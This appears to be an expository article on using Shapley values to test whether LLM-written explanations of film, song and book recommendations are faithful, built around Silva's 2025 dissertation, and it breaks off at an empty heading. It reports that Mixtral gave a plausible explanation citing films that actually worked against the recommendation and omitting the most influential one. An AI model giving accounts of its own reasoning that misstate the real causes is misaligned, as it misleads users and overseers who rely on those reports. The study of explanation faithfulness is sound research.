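# Shapley values as a reference for testing whether LLM explanations of recommendations are faithful

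## What does it mean for an LLM's explanation of a recommendation to be faithful?

A recommender system selects items for a user, such as films, songs or books, using data about that user. Large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this from a prompt alone. Given a list of a few films that someone liked, an LLM can recommend another and write a reason for its choice. The reason usually reads well, but the films it mentions may not have influenced the choice. One way to check is to measure how much each film on the list contributed to the recommendation and compare the result with the written reason. The Shapley value is one candidate for this measurement. It comes from game theory and divides the result of a joint effort among the participants, which here are the entries in the user's list. The closest study of this question is *Leveraging LLMs for Explainable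 Recommender Systems* (Silva, 2025), a master's dissertation at the Federal University of Campina Grande in Brazil, which applied Shapley values to four LLMs that recommended films, songs and books.

### An example

In the film task of Silva's study, the model receives a list of three films that a user liked and three that the user disliked, and has to name two films the user will like and two the user will not like. One user liked *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, *Charlie's Angels* and *Thelma & Louise*, and disliked *Scary Movie*, *Scream* and *Friday the 13th*. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, put *The Godfather* among the films this user would like. In a second prompt, the model received the same six films and *The Godfather*, and had to explain why the user had received that recommendation.

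Mixtral's answer described *The Godfather* as a classic crime film with strong characters and an intricate plot, which the user might enjoy because they prefer action-packed films like *Terminator 2* and *Charlie's Angels*. It added that the film is not horror, which fits the user's dislike of the other three films. It did not mention *Thelma & Louise*.

Each of the six films is an input item, meaning one entry in the prompt's information about the user. *The Godfather* is the target item, the recommendation to be explained. Silva measured the input items' influence by running the recommendation prompt many times with some of them left out and recording whether *The Godfather* was still recommended. The Shapley value summarizes those runs as one number per input item, which is positive if including the item tended to bring *The Godfather* into the recommendations and negative if including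 it tended to keep the film out.

| Input item | User's opinion | In Mixtral's explanation? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thelma & Louise* | liked | no | 0.450 |
| *Scary Movie* | disliked | yes | 0.433 |
| *Scream* | disliked | yes | 0.383 |
| *Friday the 13th* | disliked | yes | 0.133 |
| *Charlie's Angels* | liked | yes | −0.150 |
| *Terminator 2* | liked | yes | −0.250 |

The explanation and the measurement roughly agree on the disliked films, since all three pushed towards *The Godfather* and Mixtral cited all three. They are nearly opposite on the liked films, where the two that Mixtral gave as reasons worked against the recommendation, and the most influential item overall is missing from the explanation.

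### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines two terms that later work, including Silva's, has adopted. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to its output. Neither property implies the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right.

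Mixtral's explanation is plausible but unfaithful in an important part. The reverse would be an explanation such as "*The Godfather* came up because you liked *Thelma & Louise* and disliked *Scary Movie* and *Scream*, while *Terminator 2* counted against it." This would match the measured influences much better, but many users would find it baffling. It also leaves out two films, but Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) point out in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* that a faithful explanation may simplify as long as it drops nothing essential. Mixtral's explanation doesn't meet that condition because it omits the item with the highest value.

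How plausible an explanation is depends on who reads it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Similarly, a person who has seen *The Godfather* may wonder why a taste for action-packed films is a reason to recommend it. Silva found some evidence for this in a separate user study, in which 94 participants rated film explanations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Explanations that referred to the participant's own preferences were somewhat more persuasive than generic ones when the participant did not know the film, and somewhat less persuasive when the participant did.

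The same user study separates the two properties even more clearly. Each participant received four films to watch, two chosen by GPT-3.5 Turbo and two drawn at random from a list of popular titles. The model also wrote reasons for the random films, and many of these reasons referred to the participant's favourites. Reasons that cite the favourites cannot be faithful here, because the favourites played no part in the draw. Yet participants found that the preference-based explanations for the random films fit their taste better than the generic ones did. The difference was not significant for the films the model had picked.

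Experimenters can therefore vary an explanation's plausibility and truth independently. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) tests how readers' ratings change when certain prompts bar the LLM that writes the explanations from using true information about the user's preferences or the recommendation method.

### Accurate statements, causes and good reasons

Everything Mixtral wrote about the films themselves is correct. *The Godfather* is a crime film, not a horror film. But an explanation can be factually accurate about the items without being faithful, and vice versa, because faithfulness depends on whether it correctly describes how the input items led to the output.

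Maes and colleagues illustrate this with two invented explanations for recommending *The Bourne Identity*. The first says the system recommended the film because the user liked *Casino Royale*, and wrongly adds that both films take place in Paris. Despite that error, *Casino Royale* may well have driven the recommendation. The second attributes the recommendation to the film's spy protagonist, similar to those in James Bond and *Mission: Impossible*, but the system actually uses collaborative filtering, which recommends what users with similar histories liked. This explanation describes the films correctly but misstates how the system chose one. If an LLM had picked the film in the first example because it falsely associated *Casino Royale* with Paris, a faithful explanation would have to include the false statement.

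Evaluation schemes mix the two up. *HELM* (2026), a framework for rating LLM-based recommenders, defines faithfulness as accurately reflecting the rationale behind a recommendation, but checks it by comparing the attributes in the explanation with the item's metadata, alongside expert ratings. Mixtral's text about *The Godfather* would probably pass the metadata check.

The cause of a recommendation is also sometimes confused with a good reason for accepting it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that sound arguments for the right answer to a task exist independently of how any particular model arrived at its answer. In research on recommender systems, an explanation in the strict sense gives the cause, and a justification gives the user a reason to want the item. Silva concedes that the GPT-3.5 Turbo texts in the user study are closer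 to justifications. Said (2024), in *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models*, reviews the research up to late 2024 and finds that LLM texts generally also tend to argue that the recommendation makes sense for this user, without describing how the algorithm works. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the distinction by audience. User-centric explanations communicate with the customer, and model-centric ones help developers diagnose and debug. Some generated texts neither explain nor justify a recommendation, such as "it was a good movie", one of the samples from earlier text generators printed in *FIRE* (2025), a paper on faithful recommendation explanations.

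A justification can be useful even if it doesn't describe the cause of a recommendation. Someone deciding what to watch tonight may get more from a fair description of *The Godfather* than from a list of influences. But a justification becomes a problem when it is worded as a cause. Silva's second prompt is a request for the reason the user received the recommendation, so a reader may take the "preference for action-packed movies" in Mixtral's reply as the cause. A user who wanted fewer films of this kind might then delete *Terminator 2* from the profile, even though its presence on average counted against *The Godfather*. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat LLM explanations as arguments to weigh and value them for the decisions they support, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

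### Whose output needs explaining

LLMs write explanations in two different arrangements, and the test has to attribute a different output in each.

In Silva's faithfulness experiment, the LLM both recommends and explains, using separate prompts. The test has to trace the LLM's recommendation back to the input items, so the tester removes films from the recommendation prompt and checks whether the target item still appears. Removing films from the explanation prompt would instead show which films shaped the wording of the reason. Silva separated the prompts mainly to save money, since the recommendation prompt has to run again for every subset of the input items and those runs need no explanation. The separation affects how to interpret the results, because the explanation prompt gives the model the list and the recommended title but no record of the computation that produced the title.

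In the other arrangement, an LLM explains a recommendation that a different system made. Said summarises a study of this type by Lubos and colleagues (2024), in which Meta's Llama 2 wrote explanations for three kinds of conventional recommender, and 97 participants clearly preferred them to the baseline texts. Testing the faithfulness of these explanations would require running the conventional recommender with items missing. The resulting Shapley values would not depend on the LLM's internal processing, and would be the same if a person had written the explanation. The recommendation may also depend partly on information outside the user's list, such as other people's ratings in a collaborative filter. The misleading *Bourne Identity* explanation cites the right input items but misdescribes what the system did with them, which an item-by-item comparison would not catch.

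### Why the test needs a computed reference

Some conventional recommenders are transparent enough that their developers can read the causes of a recommendation directly from the model. Nobody can do this with an LLM. GPT-4o, one of the four models in Silva's study, is closed, so outsiders can only send it text and get text back. Silva used the three open models in the same way, through a paid interface, because running them locally would have cost too much. Access to the internals would not be enough to find the causes either, because the internals are billions of numbers with no labels to show which of them led the model to recommend *The Godfather*.

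When an LLM is asked to explain its recommendation, the explanation is another output of the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that an LLM generates its explanation through the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process, so genuine introspection is unlikely. Training a model to give its answer and reason together does not remove this doubt, because, as Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) observe in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, a large enough model could learn to do both tasks well without drawing on shared information.

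Human judges cannot help test whether an explanation is faithful. Their ratings measure plausibility, and a reason written by a person shows how that person would have explained a choice they did not make. The remaining option is to change the input, observe the output and calculate each item's influence from the differences. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing tests of this kind suit LLMs, whose outputs can vary between identical runs and change with trivial differences in wording. Their objection affects how far to trust the reference, but it does not provide an alternative.

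### The principle and the three steps

Testing explanations against a reference requires a rule for how a faithful explanation should relate to it. Silva took the rule from Wiegreffe and colleagues, who call it feature importance agreement. They worked with T5, a much smaller language model, which they had trained to answer a question and give a reason together. For example, one question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the answer is "have fun". They argued that if the answer and the reason are linked inside the model, the input words that matter for one should also matter for the other. They estimated which words mattered from gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change in a word's internal representation would shift the output. They then masked the words most important for the answer, retrained the model and checked whether its reasons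 got worse, and did the same in the other direction. In both directions, masking the important words did more damage than masking random ones. They present the test as a necessary condition for faithfulness and don't claim that it is sufficient.

In Silva's version, an input item that is important for the recommendation "should be present in the explanation with equal importance". Shapley values replace gradients, which closed models don't provide. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the input's influence on the answer with its influence on the reason, so a word could pass their test without ever appearing in the reason. Silva instead compares the input's influence on the recommendation with the content of the explanation. This is a stricter requirement on the wording, and arguably the one that matters to a user, who sees only the text.

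The test then has three steps. First, the tester runs the recommender on subsets of the input items to compute each item's Shapley value for the target item. Second, the tester converts the explanation into a comparable form, either by noting which input items it cites or by having another LLM rank the items by the weight the text gives them. Third, the tester compares the result with the Shapley values. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation can be partly right. Mixtral's, for example, cited three influential items but omitted one and included two that counted against the recommendation.

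## How is a Shapley value computed for each item in a user's history?

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set of players and a payoff for every group, or coalition, they could form. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the full group's payoff among its members. Here the players are the items in the user's history, and a coalition is a subset of those items, given to the recommender without the others. A value function v assigns a payoff v(S) to every coalition S. In the simplest case, v(S) is 1 if the recommender recommends the target item from S alone and 0 if it doesn't.

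### The formula in two forms

Suppose the user's list starts out empty and the items arrive one at a time. When item i arrives, v goes up, goes down or stays the same, and this can depend on which items are already there. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all the orders in which the items could arrive. With n items there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

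where the sum runs over all orders and P is the set of items that arrive before i. The orders are only a device for averaging. The tester doesn't have to shuffle the films within the prompt, and v(P) is the same number whichever way the items in P arrived.

Many orders therefore repeat the same comparison. If a coalition S has s items, those items can arrive before i in s! different orders, and the other n − s − 1 items can arrive after i in (n − s − 1)! orders. Grouping the orders in this way gives the second form,

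φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum now runs over all coalitions S that don't contain i. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives both forms and recommends the one with orders for its intuitive appeal. The one with coalitions is more practical for computing, since six items have 720 orders but only 64 coalitions. Silva writes the second form in a way that also makes the weights easier to understand: average the item's effect over all coalitions of the same size, then average the results over the n possible sizes.

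### An example with three items

Suppose a user's history contains three films, A, B and C. Either A or B is enough for the model to recommend the target item, and C has no effect. So v is 1 for every coalition that contains A or B, and 0 for the empty list and for C alone. The three films can be added in six different orders.

| Order of arrival | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives | Change when C arrives |
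|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In each order, whichever of A and B comes first gets the credit. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The coalition form gives the same result. The four coalitions without A are the empty list, {B}, {C} and {B, C}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding A changes v from 0 to 1 for the empty list and {C}, and changes nothing where B is already present, so the value of A is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

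*TracLLM* (2025), a method for tracing an LLM's output back to passages in a long input, calls this situation an existence game, because any one of the important passages is enough to produce the output. It contrasts this with a unanimity game, where the output appears only if all of them are present. If the model needed both A and B to recommend the target, whichever arrived later in each order would get the credit, and the values would again be 1/2, 1/2 and 0. A Shapley value of 1/2 therefore doesn't show whether A was one of two sufficient reasons or one of two necessary ones. The explanation "because you liked A" would be fair in the first case, but in the second it would leave out B, which the model also needed.

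### The four properties

Many other rules could divide credit among the items. Shapley showed that only his has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the values of all items add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the full list and ∅ the empty one.
- Symmetry: if adding i and adding j have the same effect on every coalition that contains neither, then i and j have the same value.
- Null player: if adding i never changes v, the value of i is 0.
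- Linearity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each item's value is the sum of its values under the two, and multiplying v by a constant multiplies every value by that constant.

The three-item example shows why only the Shapley value satisfies these properties. In a unanimity game, v is 1 if the coalition contains every member of some group T and 0 otherwise. Items outside T get nothing, by the null player property. The members of T get equal shares, by symmetry, and the shares add up to 1, by efficiency, so each member gets 1 divided by the size of T. Any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by some number, so linearity fixes its Shapley values as well. "A or B is enough" is the game for {A}, plus the game for {B}, minus the game for {A, B}. The value of A is therefore 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2, as before.

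Items are symmetric if they affect the payoff in the same way, even if they differ in other respects. Silva illustrates the formula with three children who pool their money for ice cream. Bruno has $4 and Charles has $3, but they receive equal shares because Bruno's extra dollar never buys a larger tub. Likewise, two very different films can have equal values if they affect the model's recommendations in the same way.

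Efficiency needs more care with an LLM. The textbook definition sets v(∅) to 0 because a group with no members earns nothing, and Silva's definition and *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) do the same. But an LLM that receives an empty list can still name films. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025), a study of Shapley values for LLM prompts, therefore uses the model's behaviour on an empty prompt as the starting point, so the items share only the difference that their presence makes. *FairFRESH* (2026) gives an example from a system that recommends food to households. The average Shapley values of the system's components add up to 0.616, the performance of the full system minus that of the system with every component removed. The pantry component has the largest value, 0.246, or 40% of the total.

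Linearity is useful when there are several target items. Suppose v counts how many of the model's four original film recommendations reappear when it is given only S. An input item's Shapley value for this count is the sum of its Shapley values for each film, so the tester can add those values without running the model again.

### Silva's value function

Silva uses the 0/1 function, in which v(S) is 1 if the target item r is among the recommendations the model makes from S, and 0 otherwise. Each target item has its own value function and so its own set of Shapley values. An input item can have a high value for *The Godfather* and a negative one for another film recommended to the same user.

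As written, the formula checks only whether the title appears, and treats the two films to like and the two to avoid as one set. If Mixtral had named *The Godfather* as a film to avoid instead of one to like when *Thelma & Louise* was removed from the list, v would be 1 both with and without *Thelma & Louise*. This comparison would then show no influence, even though the item had reversed the recommendation. Finding out whether Silva's program scored the replies this way would require checking the code, which is on GitHub. A stricter version would set v(S) to 1 only if the title reappears with its original label, positive or negative. It would need no further prompts, since the required reply format already includes these labels.

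### Six items: weights, steps and prompts

For any one of the six input items in Silva's film task, there are 32 coalitions of the other five to which it can be added. The formula gives these weights:

| Size of S | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Weight in sixtieths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/30 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/60 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/60 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/30 | 2 |
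| 5 | 1 | 1/6 | 10 |

Each coalition size has a total weight of 1/6, so a coalition gets more weight when few others share its size. A third of the weight goes to two comparisons, adding the item to an empty list and adding it to the other five. The second is the same as removing the item from the full list (leave-one-out). This weighting can affect the result. In *FairFRESH*, the fairness component lowers performance in coalitions of some intermediate size and gets its credit from the smallest and largest ones.

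With a 0/1 value function, adding an item changes v by 1, 0 or −1. With six items, every weight is a multiple of 1/60, so every Shapley value is too. The values for *The Godfather*, which Silva prints as decimals, are 27/60 for *Thelma & Louise*, 26/60 for *Scary Movie*, 23/60 for *Scream*, 8/60 for *Friday the 13th*, −9/60 for *Charlie's Angels* and −15/60 for *Terminator 2*. *Thelma & Louise* and *Scary Movie* differ by 1/60, the smallest nonzero gap possible with six items, which is weak evidence that one mattered more than the other.

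The six values add up to 60/60, or 1. By efficiency, v(N) − v(∅) is therefore 1, so v is 1 for the full list and 0 for the empty one. Either Mixtral did not name *The Godfather* when given no films, or the calculation set v(∅) to 0 by definition. If a model named the target item from both the full list and the empty one, and v(∅) was therefore 1, the values would add up to 0, and negative values would have to offset any positive ones.

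These two endpoints also show where the negative values come from. Adding *Terminator 2* to the empty list cannot have removed *The Godfather*, because the empty list didn't produce it. Adding *Terminator 2* to the other five films cannot have removed it either, because the full list did produce it. The −15/60 must therefore come from the 30 coalitions of one to four films. Since none of these weighs more than 2/60, adding *Terminator 2* must have removed *The Godfather* in at least eight of them. The negative value means that *Terminator 2* tended to push *The Godfather* out of the recommendations when the prompt contained only part of the list, not that it did so in the full prompt behind the user's actual recommendation.

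Computing the values exactly requires a reply for each coalition. Six items have 2⁶ = 64 coalitions, counting the full list and the empty one, so the tester sends 64 prompts per user. Each reply names four films, and the tester can check the same 64 replies for each of the four target items. The 94 users in the film task require 6,016 recommendation prompts per model. The song and book tasks also have six input items each (for songs, the playlist's title and five tracks) and cover 100 playlists and 100 readers. The three tasks together require 18,816 prompts per model, or 75,264 for the four models. The explanations add only one prompt per target item.

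The count of 64 assumes that the tester stores each reply and reuses it. Computing each item's value separately, with a new prompt for both halves of every comparison, would take 6 × 32 × 2 = 384 prompts per user. The repeated prompts could also keep the values from adding up to v(N) − v(∅). Naudot and colleagues point out that each coalition between the empty and the full list appears in the calculation with both a plus and a minus sign. These terms don't cancel if the model gives different replies to the same coalition. Storing one reply per coalition restores efficiency for the recorded replies, but it doesn't make the model more consistent.

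The number of prompts doubles with each additional item, so a list of 20 films would need more than a million per user. *Why This, Not That?* (2026), which works with longer user profiles, reduces this number by grouping each user's items into ten clusters and computing a value for each cluster.

### Graded value functions

*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) describes a conventional recommender as a model that scores every item, ranks the items by score and shows the user the top K. A 0/1 function records only whether the target item is in the top K, not how close it came. An input item that lifts the target from 50th place to just outside the top K gets no credit in that comparison, while an item that then moves it up one more place gets full credit.

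A graded function can register small effects that a 0/1 function misses, as the example with A, B and C shows. Let v(S) now be the probability that the model recommends the target item. Suppose this probability is 0.10 with no items, A or B alone raises it by 0.50, the two together raise it by 0.70, and C adds 0.05 whichever other items are present. The Shapley values are then 0.35 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.05 for C. They sum to 0.85 − 0.10, the probability with all three items minus the probability with none. If the model recommends the target whenever the probability exceeds one half, the 0/1 function gives A, B and C values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, as before.

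One graded measure is the target film's rank. This gives the Shapley calculation the single number it needs, whereas *RankSHAP* (2024) notes that the classical Shapley value cannot be applied directly to a whole ranking. A tester could ask the LLM for 20 films in order of preference and give the target 20 points for first place, 19 for second and so on, with 0 if it is missing. This works with any model that returns text, but the model may choose differently when asked for 20 films than when asked for two. A rank also depends on the other films, since *The Godfather* can drop a place because another film has become more attractive.

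The probability that the model assigns to the title is a more direct measure. An LLM writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Hou, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales*, a paper on LLM-based recommendation, score an item by the average logarithm of its tokens' probabilities:

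score = (1/L) × Σ log p(token k, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the title)

Here L is the number of tokens in the title. The tester supplies the title and records the probability the model gives each token in turn, so even a coalition from which the model would never have generated the title gets a score. Because of the logarithm, a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.01 to 0.1. Dividing by L keeps long titles from scoring lower merely because they are long. For a single target item, it does not change how the input items compare, since by linearity it divides all their Shapley values by the same number.

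Hou and colleagues don't compute Shapley values, but the score could serve as v. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses a similar payoff, the log-probability of each number the model might give as its answer, for a related kind of attribution. Each reply in Silva's task contains four titles, so the tester has to decide whether to measure the probability that *The Godfather* comes first or the probability that it appears anywhere among the four. An input item may also raise the scores of *The Godfather* and every rival by the same amount. Hou and colleagues address this in their own tests by measuring the target's margin in the ranking, which compares it with other candidates.

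All of these scores require token probabilities. According to the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, some closed models, such as GPT-5 and Claude, don't provide them, and others, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, provide them only for the most likely tokens. A short list of likely tokens is of little use when the model is unlikely to name the film being scored, which will be the case for many coalitions. The post adds that Shapley values can still be computed from a fixed output without the probabilities, but they will be much rougher. A tester could get the probabilities for the three open models in Silva's study by running them on suitable hardware, an expense Silva avoided.

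Text alone can also yield a graded value. Naudot and colleagues allow for several replies per coalition and define v(S) as the average result. For a recommender, this would be the share of replies that contain the target item. Collecting 20 replies per coalition would raise the number of prompts per user from 64 to 1,280. The method also needs replies that vary, but Silva set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero to make replies more stable. Raising the temperature would make the frequencies informative, but they would describe the model under different conditions from those in which it made the recommendation.

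Naudot and colleagues' experiments use another value function, the similarity between the reply to a coalition and the reply to the full input. This captures changes anywhere in the reply, so in Silva's task it would mix the influence on *The Godfather* with the influence on the other three titles. In *Shapley Value-driven Data Pruning for Recommender Systems* (2025), the players are also a user's past interactions, but the value function is the reduction in the model's training loss, a measure of its errors on the training data. A high Shapley value there means that an interaction is useful for training, but does not show why the system recommended a particular film.

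For testing explanations, the 0/1 function has the advantage of matching the question in Silva's second prompt about why the user received this recommendation. A probability shows how strongly each item moved the model towards the film, even when that made no difference to what the user saw. The choice between them can change whether an explanation is judged faithful. If the model in the example cited film C as a minor reason, this would be an error under the 0/1 function but correct under the probability.

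## Why use Shapley values rather than another measure of influence?

The simplest way to measure an item's influence is to remove it from the full list and see whether the model still recommends the target item. This is called leave-one-out, and for six films it takes seven prompts per user instead of 64. It fails when either of two films, A or B, is enough for the recommendation, because removing one changes nothing while the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both films 0, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2.

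*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which selects passages for an LLM to read, gives an example of this failure. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which every LLM agent in a team has a clone. If any one agent is removed, its clone still does the same work, so leave-one-out gives no agent any credit. The two measures can also differ without such duplication. In one workflow with three agents, the reference values were 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0. Leave-one-out remains attractive because it takes little compute, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to approximate it for every passage in a long input.

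Another weakness of leave-one-out is that, in Silva's task, its values can only be 0 or 1. The model has already recommended the target item from the full list, so v(N) is 1, and removing a film either leaves v at 1 or lowers it to 0. With no negative values, leave-one-out could not show that *Terminator 2* tended to keep *The Godfather* out of the recommendations. It also sorts the films into only two groups, which is too coarse for checking whether an explanation gives each film the right weight.

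Whether a redundant item deserves credit depends on the purpose. *MinShap* (2026) is about choosing which inputs a predictive model should keep. In its example, X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome. X1 and X2 add nothing once X3 is known, but their Shapley values can still be positive because each contributes when the others are missing. Someone looking for the smallest useful set of inputs would want those values to be zero. When testing explanations, giving films A and B both a value of zero would be misleading, because it would count against any explanation that cited either one.

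### "Either was enough" and "both were necessary"

The opposite of leave-one-out is to give the model A alone and see whether the target appears. This fails when the model needs A and B together. *TracLLM* describes this problem for texts in an LLM's input. The table compares the measures in the two cases, assuming that A and B are the only items and that the model does not produce the target when given an empty list.

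| Measure | Either A or B is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of A alone, v(A) − v(∅) | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out for A, v(AB) − v(B) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction of A and B | −1 | +1 |

With two items, the Shapley value is the average of the first two rows. It therefore picks up A's influence in both cases, but it can't tell them apart. The interaction can, because it is the second row minus the first:

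v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either film is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when the model needs both. A negative interaction means the two items partly replace each other, a positive one means they reinforce each other, and zero means the effect of one does not depend on the other. The same calculation works with a graded value function. For the probabilities in the earlier example, the interaction of A and B is 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0.10 = −0.30, so the films are partial substitutes.

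In a longer list, the interaction of two films can depend on which other films are present. With six films, the other four form 16 coalitions, and the tester can calculate the interaction for each and average the results. The 64 stored replies are enough to do this for all 15 pairs of films. Silva's comparison uses only the Shapley values, but a tester could add the interactions and the leave-one-out values without sending another prompt.

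### LIME, gradients and attention

LIME is another widely used method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It changes the input in many ways, records the outputs and fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum of the input items, to imitate the original model near that input. The weights serve as measures of influence, so their accuracy depends on how well the simple model fits the original. They need not add up to v(N) − v(∅).

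Silva chooses Shapley values over LIME because of their four properties and because a simple model is difficult to fit to recommendations. The second reason is weak for this test, so the case for Shapley values rests mainly on their properties. A system that returns lists of titles would be hard to imitate, but the value function has already reduced each reply to a 0 or a 1 for one target item, and fitting a weighted sum to 64 such results is easy. In the two-item cases above, an ordinary least-squares fit to the four coalitions gives A and B weights of 1/2 each, the same as their Shapley values. With six items the results can differ, because an equally weighted fit counts all 32 comparisons for a film equally, while the Shapley formula gives a third of the weight to those with the smallest and largest coalitions.

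Using every coalition guarantees the exact Shapley values of the recorded v, without sampling error. Silva also writes that it guarantees faithful values, but that depends on whether v measures the right thing.

Gradients require access to the model's internals and measure only the effect of a tiny change in the numbers that represent a film's title, which can be quite different from the effect of deleting the title. Integrated gradients, a related method, adds up the gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Its values sum to the difference between the two outputs, but the steps between a list with the title and one without it are not lists that any user could submit.

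Attention weights also require access to the model's internals. They show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token at a given step of its calculation. An LLM has many sets of these weights, and a large weight does not guarantee that removing the token would change the recommendation.

### Do the axioms fit the idea of importance?

Critics of Shapley values start by questioning the properties that favour them. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that a fair rule for dividing a payoff is not automatically a good measure of importance. They first question linearity, because the sum of two games often has no clear meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the requirement "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms in their list. Without linearity, the Shapley value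 is no longer the only rule that satisfies the axioms. Another rule could satisfy the remaining ones by giving zero to items that never change v and dividing the total equally among the others.

Adding games is meaningful for a recommender, since the game that counts how many of four recommendations reappear is the sum of the four separate games. This makes linearity reasonable, but doesn't prove that it is part of what importance means. The alternative rule, which doesn't require linearity, divides credit equally among the films that affect v. All six films in the *Godfather* example affect v for at least one combination of films, so each would get 1/6, including *Terminator 2*, and the ranking from 0.450 to −0.250 would disappear. A tester who wants a ranking therefore has a practical reason to accept linearity, but should not claim that fairness alone requires the ranking.

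Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies independent inputs, each averaging zero. Unless all the inputs are known, the expected output is zero, so every input receives an equal share of the final output even if one is much larger than the rest. This matters less when the inputs are whole films, which have no numerical size. If a model recommends the target only when all six films are present, equal shares of 1/6 are sensible.

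Each comparison in the Shapley formula helps explain why the model does better with S and i than with S alone. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that averaging these comparisons over every S gives a sensible summary, because people find some contrasts more meaningful than others. They borrow an example in which beetles with either of two mutations grow unusually long wings at certain temperatures. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that the temperature is the better explanation because it is necessary, whereas neither mutation is.

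For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The ranking agrees with Lipton, but the mutations still get some credit. Leave-one-out gives 1, 0 and 0, which matches his preference exactly. This objection to Shapley values applies in full to the recommendation test, where the same pattern could occur with three liked films, one that is necessary for the recommendation and two that are interchangeable. Silva counts an item as important if its value is above 0.1, so an explanation that named only the necessary film would seem to have missed two important ones.

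Shapley values also depend on what counts as a player. Suppose any film on a list is enough by itself for the model to recommend the target. Each film then gets 1/2 if there are two films, but only 1/10 if there are ten. None of the ten is above Silva's cutoff, although the model would recommend the target from any one of them. This can't happen with six films, because each would get 1/6, which is above the cutoff. In the song task, each track's title and artist together count as one player. Splitting them into two players could change the values of all the other tracks.

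Kumar and colleagues also warn against using Shapley values as advice. In their example, a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x is 1. The score is already at its maximum, but the Shapley value is positive, which might suggest raising x. The same mistake can't be made with a film that is already in the list, because its presence can't be increased. A user can delete the film, but the Shapley value may differ from the effect of doing so, because it averages 32 differences and only one of them is the effect of deleting the film from the full list.

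### One theorem, many value functions

The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values applies once the value function v is fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that researchers have defined v in many ways for the same model and obtained very different results. They conclude that the uniqueness theorem alone cannot justify any one of these versions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, states that the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley analysis.

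Their second premise is that the four properties hold for v but may fail for the model. One common version of v fixes the inputs in S and averages the model's output over the cases in the data that share those values. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to a model that computes y² and ignores another input, x. In the data, the rare case with x = 5 also has y = 5, and all other cases have small values of both, so knowing x reveals y. For that rare case, x and y each get about 11.25, half the difference between the output of 25 and the average of 2.5, although the model never uses x. They propose Baseline Shapley instead, which replaces each input outside S with a fixed reference value and runs the model. An input that the model ignores then always gets zero.

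Silva's value function avoids the problem with x. The tester runs the recommender on a shorter list and doesn't average over other users, so a film cannot gain credit merely because people who like it also tend to like another film on the list. A film that never affects the model's reply has a value of zero. The procedure resembles Baseline Shapley with an empty space as the reference value, and the choice of that reference raises other problems.

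The broader objection still holds. The theorem doesn't determine whether v should be a 0/1 result, a probability or a rank, so a result such as "*Thelma & Louise* had a Shapley value of 0.450" is incomplete without the definition of v.

### Irrelevant inputs with nonzero values

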